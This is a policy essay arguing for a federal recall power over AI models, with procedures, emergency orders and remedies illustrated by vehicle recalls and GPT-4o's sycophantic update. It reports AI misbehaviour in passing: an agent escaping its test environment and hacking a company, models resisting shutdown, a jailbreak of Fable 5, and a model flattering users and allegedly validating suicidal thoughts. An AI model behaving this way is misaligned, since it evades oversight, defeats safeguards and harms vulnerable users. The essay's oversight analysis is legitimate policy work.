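No American agency has a recall power written for AI models, although people have asked Congress for one since at least 2023. That July, Stuart Russell told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems that break safety rules should be recalled from the market. At the same hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more weight on testing and auditing models before release. He also warned that a developer loses control of a model after releasing its weights.

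Two months later, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, advised developers to make their own preparations for dangerous faults. They recommended response teams, thresholds set in advance, and contracts telling customers that their access might be restricted. They also noted that a developer might hesitate to pull a model because it could lose ground to a less careful competitor. This risk is a good argument for a law, because a regulator can hold both companies to the same rule.

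### Two bills for catastrophes

In July 2026, soon after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, U.S. House members introduced two bipartisan bills that would let officials switch a model off. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

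Neither bill would create a recall power like NHTSA's. An order under the FRONTIER Act requires an imminent risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encouraged suicidal users one at a time would not meet that threshold. The Kill Switch Act applies after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths through behavior nobody intended. It also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", whose broad definition could include a model disobeying its developer in any "high-stakes context".

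The FRONTIER Act also leaves Anthropic's main defense of Fable 5 unresolved. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", which seems to favor a developer whose rivals' models give the same help. But the bill's exemption for information that people can find elsewhere does not apply if the only other source is an AI model.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also wants an emergency power, subject to prompt court review (*Frontier AI Framework*, 2026).

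On the other side, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) counts the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks among those who dismiss most of the dangers as hypothetical, though even Sacks has conceded that the hacking risks from Anthropic's Mythos models are "more on the real side". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

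### What officials can find out now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a general reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither law lets the state recall a model.

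The FRONTIER Act would also set a 72-hour limit and, unlike California's law, would count a loss of control as an incident even if it killed or injured no one. Neither the bill nor California's law lists a jailbreak as an incident, so a developer that learned of one like Fable 5's would have to report it only if it led to one of the listed harms.

The bill would replace the states' rules on incident reporting, transparency and outside audits. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving neither federal nor state rules in force. An earlier draft would have overridden more state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the broader override would make it do more harm than good.

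Leicht and Phillips-Robins believe that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has more AI expertise than any other part of the government, but it relies on developers' cooperation. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That month, OpenAI proposed that CAISI test models before release but have no power to block their release (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

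Private evaluators have some of the closest access to AI models of anyone outside the developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Since October 2026, outside evaluators have also worked on site at some developers, with limits on what they can see and publish.

Even a narrow limit on publication could hide the most important evidence, for example if a developer thought that evidence would help competitors. Embedded evaluators might well notice a defect before anyone else outside the company, but the public could not always check their reasons. A recall agency should be able to read the evaluators' full reports. Developers might then invite fewer evaluators in, so the law would have to require some outside access.

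### From incident report to order

An AI recall procedure could follow the stages that ODI uses for vehicles, with shorter deadlines and more evidence from the developer at the start:

| Step and time allowed | What goes in | Standard | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report (3 days) | Serious incidents, reproducible safeguard failures, and a log of version changes | Reasonable belief that the failure happened | The agency investigates or records why not |
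| Demand for evidence (10 days) | Conversation logs and access to archived versions | A specific suspected failure in a specific version | The developer answers under oath |
| Engineering analysis (45 days) | Reruns, estimated failure rates, tests of comparable models | A significant number of dangerous failures, given their severity | The agency goes on, or closes the case with published reasons |
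| Initial decision (7 days) | The agency's evidence | A prima facie case | The developer gets all the evidence; the public gets a version that does not teach the attack |
| Reply and hearing (21 days) | The developer's own tests, outside comments, cross-examination | The developer can rebut the presumption of a defect | An independent hearing judge finds the facts |
| Order (14 days) | The judge's findings | More likely than not that the defect exists | The agency orders a recall or closes the case |
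| Court review | The hearing record | Depends on the severity of the order | The court upholds, narrows or cancels the order |

The time limits add up to 100 days from incident to order, about half the time NHTSA took with the DTN inflators. Most of the time saved could come from the engineering analysis, because AI investigators don't have to collect parts from salvage yards. A rare failure with an unknown trigger could take longer to analyze, so the agency should be able to extend the analysis once if it publishes its reasons.

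Deadlines alone would not prevent delay, since NHTSA missed its deadline on Belt's Tesla petition by about three years. An AI recall law should let petitioners ask a court to force a decision once the deadline has passed.

The version log would cover changes to weights, filters and standing instructions. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report on a new or substantially modified model, but a revised filter might not count as a substantial modification. GM's unannounced change to its ignition switch shows how much trouble an unreported change can cause. Software could produce most of the log automatically, and the developer would also have to keep each version in a form that investigators could run.

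Developers will report more if a prompt report does not automatically lead to a fine. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that people in aviation who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline. By contrast, Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that after the June shutdown, AI executives who found a dangerous ability in a new model might hesitate to tell the government. A developer that reports a fault in time should still have to fix it, but the agency should fine the developer only for concealment or for failing to act. Employees who report also need protection, which the FRONTIER Act's earlier draft offered but the introduced bill does not.

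The Kill Switch Act would let officials subpoena testimony and documents. The FRONTIER Act would not, but it would give them a limited way to investigate, so the Canary Institute's critique slightly overstates the gap when it concludes that the bill grants no investigative authority at all. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers and open their records to them. After an incident, officials could order an extra assessment and read the unredacted report and the material behind it. But this would apply to only about five companies, and the verifiers would work for the developers they assess.

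An agency should have its own power to demand logs and run tests. Investigators could run archived versions of the model on the developer's computers, so the agency would not need its own copy of the weights, which would be one more target for spies. They could then check the results against a random sample of real conversations, with names removed.

### An emergency order that lapses without evidence

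A hundred days is too long if a jailbreak might let people attack hospitals next week. The agency should be able to restrict a model at once when it has credible evidence that a particular failure could seriously harm many people before the ordinary procedure ends. The danger is that officials can then keep a model offline without proving anything, as the June order showed.

One solution is to make the order lapse after seven days unless a federal judge has seen the evidence. Similarly, a restraining order that a federal court issues without notice to the other side normally expires within 14 days. The judge could extend the agency's order up to three times, by 30 days each, but only if the agency brought new evidence for each extension. The order could then last at most 97 days, by which time the ordinary procedure should be nearly finished.

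The two House bills differ from this proposal mainly in how long a developer must wait for a judge:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Seven-day order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the developer | All the information relied on, if it asks for a hearing | No express duty to provide it | In writing, on the first day |
| First review | Hearing held by the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses, decided within 30 days of the request | Request to the Secretary, who has five days; silence means no | Federal judge, within seven days |
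| Access to a court | After a final order, apart from constitutional claims | Straight away, in the D.C. Circuit | Automatic |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding | None | 7 days, then up to three periods of 30 |

The FRONTIER Act has several protections worth copying. The order must describe any repair that would remove the danger and state what would end the restrictions. The Secretary must lift it once the danger has passed, and can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. But Fable 5 was offline for only 19 days, and under this bill the whole episode could have ended before any court had jurisdiction to examine the evidence.

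Under a seven-day rule, Lutnick would have had to bring his evidence to a judge by June 19. Anthropic could have answered with its tests showing that weaker models wrote the same exploit code, and CAISI's researchers could have testified about the safeguards. Based on the evidence now public, the government would probably have had to narrow the order or let it lapse. If it had secret intelligence about foreign spies, it could have shown the judge privately.

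The rule works less well when the danger is real but slow to prove. Suppose early tests suggest that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Confirming this might take months of laboratory work, so a judge who demanded proof of a defect after a week would put the model back online. At the first review, the agency should need only a credible test result and a plan for the remaining work. It should need stronger evidence for each extension.

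Even with a seven-day limit, an official who wanted to punish a company could shut down its model on flimsy evidence and let the order lapse, costing the company about 2% of the model's annual revenue. The agency should have to publish its reasons even when an order lapses, and a developer that shows there was no credible evidence should be able to recover its legal costs.

None of this would help if officials could use another law instead. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military-intelligence use, so the government might argue that a similar order fell outside the rule. The bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, but a developer would have to sue to show the real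 reason. A clause that applied to any order cutting off the general public's access to a model, whatever reason officials gave, would be harder to avoid.

### A fresh trial or deference to the agency

A carmaker that fights a recall order gets a fresh trial, which protects it from a careless or biased agency but is slow. The X-car trial lasted 14 months, while the two versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI compared were two months apart. By the time a judge ruled on an AI model, hardly anyone might still be using the disputed version.

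The FRONTIER Act, at the other extreme, would let a court overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The judge would consider whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable, not whether it was right. The only earlier hearing would be before the Secretary or someone the Secretary had chosen, so a developer could lose its model without anyone independent deciding the facts.

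It makes sense for a court to defer to the findings behind a recall if someone independent has already heard the evidence. If a judge who does not report to the investigators held the hearing and allowed cross-examination, which NHTSA's public meetings do not, an appeals court could accept the findings as long as substantial evidence supported them. The Senate's 1973 vehicle bill would have used much the same test.

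That is enough protection for an order to repair a hosted model, because the developer can usually reverse the repair if the agency turns out to be wrong. Permanent withdrawal could destroy a business, so the government should have to prove its case again at trial. Few judges know much about AI, but federal judges can appoint neutral experts.

### Which agency should hold the power

Members of Congress have proposed different departments to oversee AI. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gave a role to the Energy Secretary. The two July bills named Commerce and Homeland Security.

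A new agency could concentrate on safety, whereas the Commerce Department also promotes American industry. But it would have to compete with CAISI and the developers for a small number of experts. An agency can have legal powers but too little skill to use them well, as NHTSA did when some of its screeners handled air bag cases without air bag training. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also warn that if civilian agencies can't respond to AI dangers, the military and intelligence agencies will probably step in, with more secrecy and fewer ways to challenge their decisions.

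Formal independence would now give the agency less protection from politics than it once did. The Canary Institute's critique notes that the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. The critique still recommends creating any investigative body by statute, and gives a persuasive example. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created by executive order in 2022, produced a valuable report on a breach at Microsoft, but the government dissolved it by memo in January 2025 during another investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established by statute, has lasted about sixty years.

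The best choice for now is probably to expand CAISI by statute, giving it its own budget and the power to demand evidence, and to have a separate Commerce Department official issue the orders. Developers might share less with CAISI if its findings could lead to a recall, which is another reason to make the important disclosures compulsory. The FRONTIER Act falls short here because it appropriates no money and would put the system under an official who has no fixed term and is appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

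CAISI should also publish its technical findings with every order, even when it disagrees with the order. A Commerce Secretary could still overrule the experts, but would have to do so openly. In June, Anthropic was the public's only source for what CAISI's researchers thought of Fable 5's safeguards.

### Recall after release or licensing before it

Some people want the government to stop dangerous models before the public can use them. The think tank Third Way argues in *Check Before Launch* that CAISI should decide whether a model is safe to release. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has suggested a system like the one for new drugs. ARI's *After Mythos* calls for independent checks before release and a "safety case", in which the developer gives its evidence that a model is safe enough for a given use and states its assumptions and remaining doubts.

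The argument for licensing is strongest for open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover modified copies, but they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly help them break the order, not other people who had already downloaded the weights. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon therefore needs to happen before the developer publishes it.

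For hosted models, licensing would miss rare failures that appear only in public use, and it would delay too many harmless products. A licensing office would have to judge every new model, whereas a recall agency can concentrate on those that show signs of trouble. Licensing would also give officials regular opportunities to favor companies they like. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that getting a model approved in 2026 already depended as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

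A sensible compromise would require the government to test models before release for the few abilities that could cause mass deaths, and would let it block a release only on those grounds. This requirement should apply most strictly to open-weight models. Everything else could go on sale without approval, as cars do, provided an agency could order a recall afterwards.

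## What remedies a recall of an AI model could order

A car owner has to take a recalled car to a dealer, and many never do. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. For cars up to three years old, the rate is about 87%. An AI developer can correct a hosted model without asking users to do anything, which avoids the main weakness of vehicle recalls. But most corrections take something away from users, so an agency has to choose among them more carefully than it would choose a repair for a cracked wheel.

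### Why a third of recalled cars go unrepaired

A manufacturer must mail a letter to each registered owner within 60 days of reporting a recall, even if no repair is ready. Many letters don't reach the right person. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been getting its notices. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired cars change owners, or have an owner who moves, every year.

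Owners who get the letter may misunderstand it. Some owners of cars with Takata's exploding inflators thought the air bag might just fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would keep them safe. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair. Some of the unrepaired cars have been scrapped or exported, so the share still on the road is less than a third.

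During the Takata recalls, letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times as many repairs as the manufacturers' notices alone. Repairs at the owner's home and free loan cars also helped. More recently, four states notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls, and nearly 2 million repairs followed, though some of those owners would have acted anyway. NHTSA admits that there is little rigorous research on which methods cause people to act.

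Compelling owners to get repairs worked best. Australia refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata inflators, and 99.9% of the affected vehicles were dealt with. NHTSA can't force owners to get a repair, and it points out that a registration ban would fall hardest on poorer households, which tend to own older cars. It has been slow even to add electronic notices to recall letters. Congress told it to require them in 2015, but its second attempt at a rule, *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025), was still a proposal in April 2026.

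### Notice after the model is fixed

Notice may be necessary even when a developer can update a hosted model faster than Tesla updated its cars, because the update does not correct answers the model has already given. Someone who wrote down a wrong drug dose last week still has it, and faulty code that the model wrote may be running in a company's product.

The developer can often use its logs to identify the people who received faulty answers, and it should notify them first. The notice should describe the failure in plain words. The independent monitor of the Takata recalls found that "kill" and "explode" moved owners to act more than "defective" did. If the notice said only that the model had been improved, users would not know whether to distrust an old answer.

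Businesses that build on the model need a separate notice, because a correction can break a product they tested with the old version. They usually access the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The developer often doesn't know who uses these businesses' products, so the order should require the businesses to pass the warning on to their users.

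### From user limits to shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the corrections available to a developer into five groups: limits on users, limits on frequency of access, limits on capabilities, limits on uses, and shutdown. The table adds notice, patches, rollback and retraining. Its times are rough estimates for a hosted model.

| Remedy | Defect it suits | Time needed | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
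| Notice | Bad answers that people may still rely on | Days | Very little |
| Limits on users | Misuse by identifiable people, or an ability that is safe only in trusted hands | Hours | Access for harmless users who can't prove who they are |
| Limits on frequency | Attacks that need many attempts | Hours | Heavy but legitimate use |
| Patch to a filter or standing instructions | A known, narrow failure | Hours to weeks | Some harmless requests |
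| Limits on capabilities | Failures tied to one feature, such as web browsing | Hours to days | Products that need the feature |
| Ban on a use | Errors that are dangerous only in certain jobs | Days | Products in that field |
| Rollback | A fault that came in with an update | About a day | The update's improvements |
| Retraining | A fault in the weights that filters miss | Weeks to months | Possibly behavior unrelated to the fault |
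| Shutdown | A severe danger that nothing narrower controls | Hours | Everything built on the model |

Limiting how often each account can use a model can be useful against a jailbreak. A program that could otherwise make 300 attempts in an afternoon would need a month at ten a day. The attacker could get around the limit by opening 30 accounts, so it works best if the developer also verifies its users' identities.

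Capability limits can be precise. If safeguards weaken in long conversations, the developer can reduce how much earlier text the model takes into account, or restart the session after a set number of messages. Either limit would remove the danger but also prevent users from working on long projects with the model. A ban on a particular use is harder to enforce, because the developer has to know what its customers are doing.

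Retraining may be a less thorough repair than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues note that a common method, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, steers it away from dangerous output without removing the underlying ability. A jailbreak might still bring that ability out.

A recall order could also combine remedies. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, people use a model to run automated political sabotage and steal trade secrets. The developer cuts the number of requests allowed per hour, exempts approved customers such as emergency services, and spends several months tracing the culprits before lifting the limit. An order could similarly start with a quick restriction and replace it with a patch once one was ready.

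An AI agency should usually let the developer decide how to fix the defect, as vehicle law does with carmakers, because the developer knows the model best. The order should set a deadline and the required result, such as a maximum failure rate. In an emergency the agency may have to choose the first restriction itself.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI carried out something close to a voluntary recall in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

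OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more flattering. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

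The tests before release mostly looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it trusted the favorable results over the testers' impressions. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly.

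By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly to avoid causing new problems, and some users had the faulty version for about five days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later promised to test for sycophancy, treat faults in behavior as a reason to block a release, and announce even small updates.

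The rollback of GPT-4o's April update was extremely fast by the standards of vehicle recalls, but a rollback also brings back whatever was wrong with the earlier version. Alice Carrier, who was 24, killed herself on July 2, 2025, two months after the rollback. In *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), her mother alleges that GPT-4o fostered emotional dependence, validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from calling crisis lines. If these allegations are accurate, undoing the update was not enough to make GPT-4o safe for vulnerable users.

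The suit asks the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when someone discusses methods of suicide, and to build in refusals that nobody can circumvent. Ending the conversation would prevent further dangerous answers, but it could leave a person in crisis without any suggestion of where to find help. A measurable limit on failures would be easier to enforce than a requirement that refusals resist every jailbreak.

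### Checking the correction

The agency should first rerun the failed conversations, many times each, on the corrected version of the model. That test is too easy if the developer has trained the model or its filter on the same conversations, so the agency should keep some failures secret and write new variations on the others.

The number of tests needed depends on what the order demands. Suppose the old version gave a dangerous answer in one of every 500 conversations about suicide, and the order requires a tenfold improvement, to one in 5,000. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 15,000 relevant conversations without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the new version meets the limit. They would need more if the new version gave even one dangerous answer.

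A correction can also cause new faults. The remedy NHTSA wanted for the X-car would have lengthened its stopping distance. Similarly, a filter against suicide instructions might block a nurse's question about overdoses. A recall order for an AI model could therefore cap how often the corrected model refuses a fixed set of harmless requests. Testers should also repeat the general safety tests on the finished version, since OpenAI's April changes had each looked fine on their own.

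The developer can then release the correction to a small share of users and watch the results. For a model with 500 million conversations a week and one dangerous failure per million, a 1% share is 5 million conversations. If the correction did nothing, those should produce about five failures a week, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.7%. A week without a failure would therefore be good evidence of some improvement, as long as reviewers could recognize nearly all the failures. User ratings would not be a substitute, because they were misleading in April 2025.

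O'Brien and colleagues suggest that outsiders might certify the results before a developer restores a model it has shut down. Carrier's suit seeks quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Outside checks make sense, but the flattering version of GPT-4o was released and withdrawn within five days, so a quarterly audit could miss a fault like that. It would be better to require a check whenever the developer changes the part of the model or safeguards that the order covers.

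### People who depend on the old model

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users lost working routines they had built around the older models. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported that others disliked GPT-5's colder manner and that the backlash forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back.

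OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. When it announced the decision, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still have been several hundred thousand people. Some of them tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

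OpenAI did not present either withdrawal as a response to a safety defect, but the reaction shows how difficult it would be to recall a model because users rely on it emotionally. The people most at risk from the model may also be the most distressed to lose it, and they could turn to a homemade copy with weaker safeguards. For this defect, the agency could order the company to patch the dangerous replies immediately and to give users a few weeks' notice before withdrawing the model, with information about where to find help. Some people would stay attached to the model for longer, but a sudden withdrawal seems riskier.

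Businesses need time for more practical reasons. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company let business customers keep GPT-4o inside their customized versions of ChatGPT for another seven weeks and kept the model available through its API. OpenAI's *Model release notes* gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice of one later retirement and 30 days' notice of another. Anthropic's customers got no notice in June 2026. A recall order could allow 90 days for a milder fault, but not for a serious danger. The order would also have to cover the API, or the defective model would keep running in other companies' products.

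Some customers can't safely do without a model even for an hour. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange a fallback for them in advance, such as an older model or human staff. Another option is to exempt critical customers from the shutdown, as the developer did in the sabotage scenario. This is reasonable when the danger comes from other people's misuse, but if the model itself gives wrong answers, a hospital should be among the first to stop using it. Attackers might also take over exempt accounts, which is why the developer in another of the paper's scenarios shuts out even its approved customers.

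Refunds are simple for subscribers but small. Someone who lost the only suitable model for 19 days of a 30-day month could fairly ask for about 63% of the monthly fee. A business that had to rebuild its product would lose far more, and people who use a model for free would get nothing. Refunds should accompany a withdrawal and never replace a repair. Otherwise, a developer could pay a small sum and leave the dangerous version running.

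### Copies the developer can't reach

A developer can correct a hosted model almost completely, except for answers already given and any copies of the weights that partners hold. For open-weight models, O'Brien and colleagues consider the restrictions in their framework largely unenforceable. Downloaded weights can also last indefinitely, unlike cars with unrepaired defects, which eventually wear out.

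An agency could still order the developer to do several things:

- Remove the defective version from its own site and ask other sites to remove or label their copies.
- Publish a corrected version, with a warning that explains the danger without teaching an attack.
- Notify every business it knows to be using the model.

The law could also give the agency power over companies that run open-weight models for other people. A few large hosts could move many users to the corrected version at once, much as a developer does with its own model. Users who run the model themselves would have to switch voluntarily, so the corrected version should be at least as useful as the old one. Nobody could calculate a reliable completion rate, because the number of copies is unknown.

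These measures would work fairly well for accidental faults. A clinic that learns its model gives wrong doses has no reason to keep it. The measures would do almost nothing about deliberate misuse, because an attacker will keep the old copy.

The only remedy left may then be to protect the systems under attack. In the scenario that ends with a complete shutdown, thieves have leaked the weights of one company's model, and attackers use it to defeat the filters on another company's hosted model. The second company takes its model offline, trains and tests better defenses against the leaked one, and then restores service. It can't recall the leaked model, and it bears the cost of the first company's leak.

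### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has already ordered companies to destroy AI models because of unlawful data practices, rather than defects in the models. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces these orders to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. When a company has obtained or used data unlawfully, the FTC may require it to delete the data and any algorithm derived from it "in whole or in part". Otherwise the company could keep the profitable product it had made with the data.

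The FTC's orders concern how a company got its data, whereas a recall would concern what the model does. Whether a model's training data was lawful doesn't determine whether the model is dangerous. Wilf-Townsend also argues that model deletion could be grossly disproportionate. The usual wording would require a company to delete a huge model because of a tiny amount of unlawful data, even if that data contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. He proposes that courts consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would work. When he wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion, and no statute specifically provided for it.

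Carrier's suit seeks the deletion of models built from conversations with Alice and other vulnerable users, if OpenAI obtained those conversations without appropriate safeguards. OpenAI might have to destroy a model that millions of people use, even if those conversations had no noticeable effect on it. Private plaintiffs could use the threat of deletion to extract large settlements for small claims.

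Deleting a model's weights would rarely add much to a recall. Once a developer has taken a hosted model offline, deletion protects the public only against theft or later reuse of the weights. It also destroys the archived version, which investigators may need in order to check a correction or discover that the original finding was wrong. An agency should normally order the developer to keep a sealed copy. It should consider deletion only after any court case has ended, and only for a model that has no legitimate use or is too dangerous to store.
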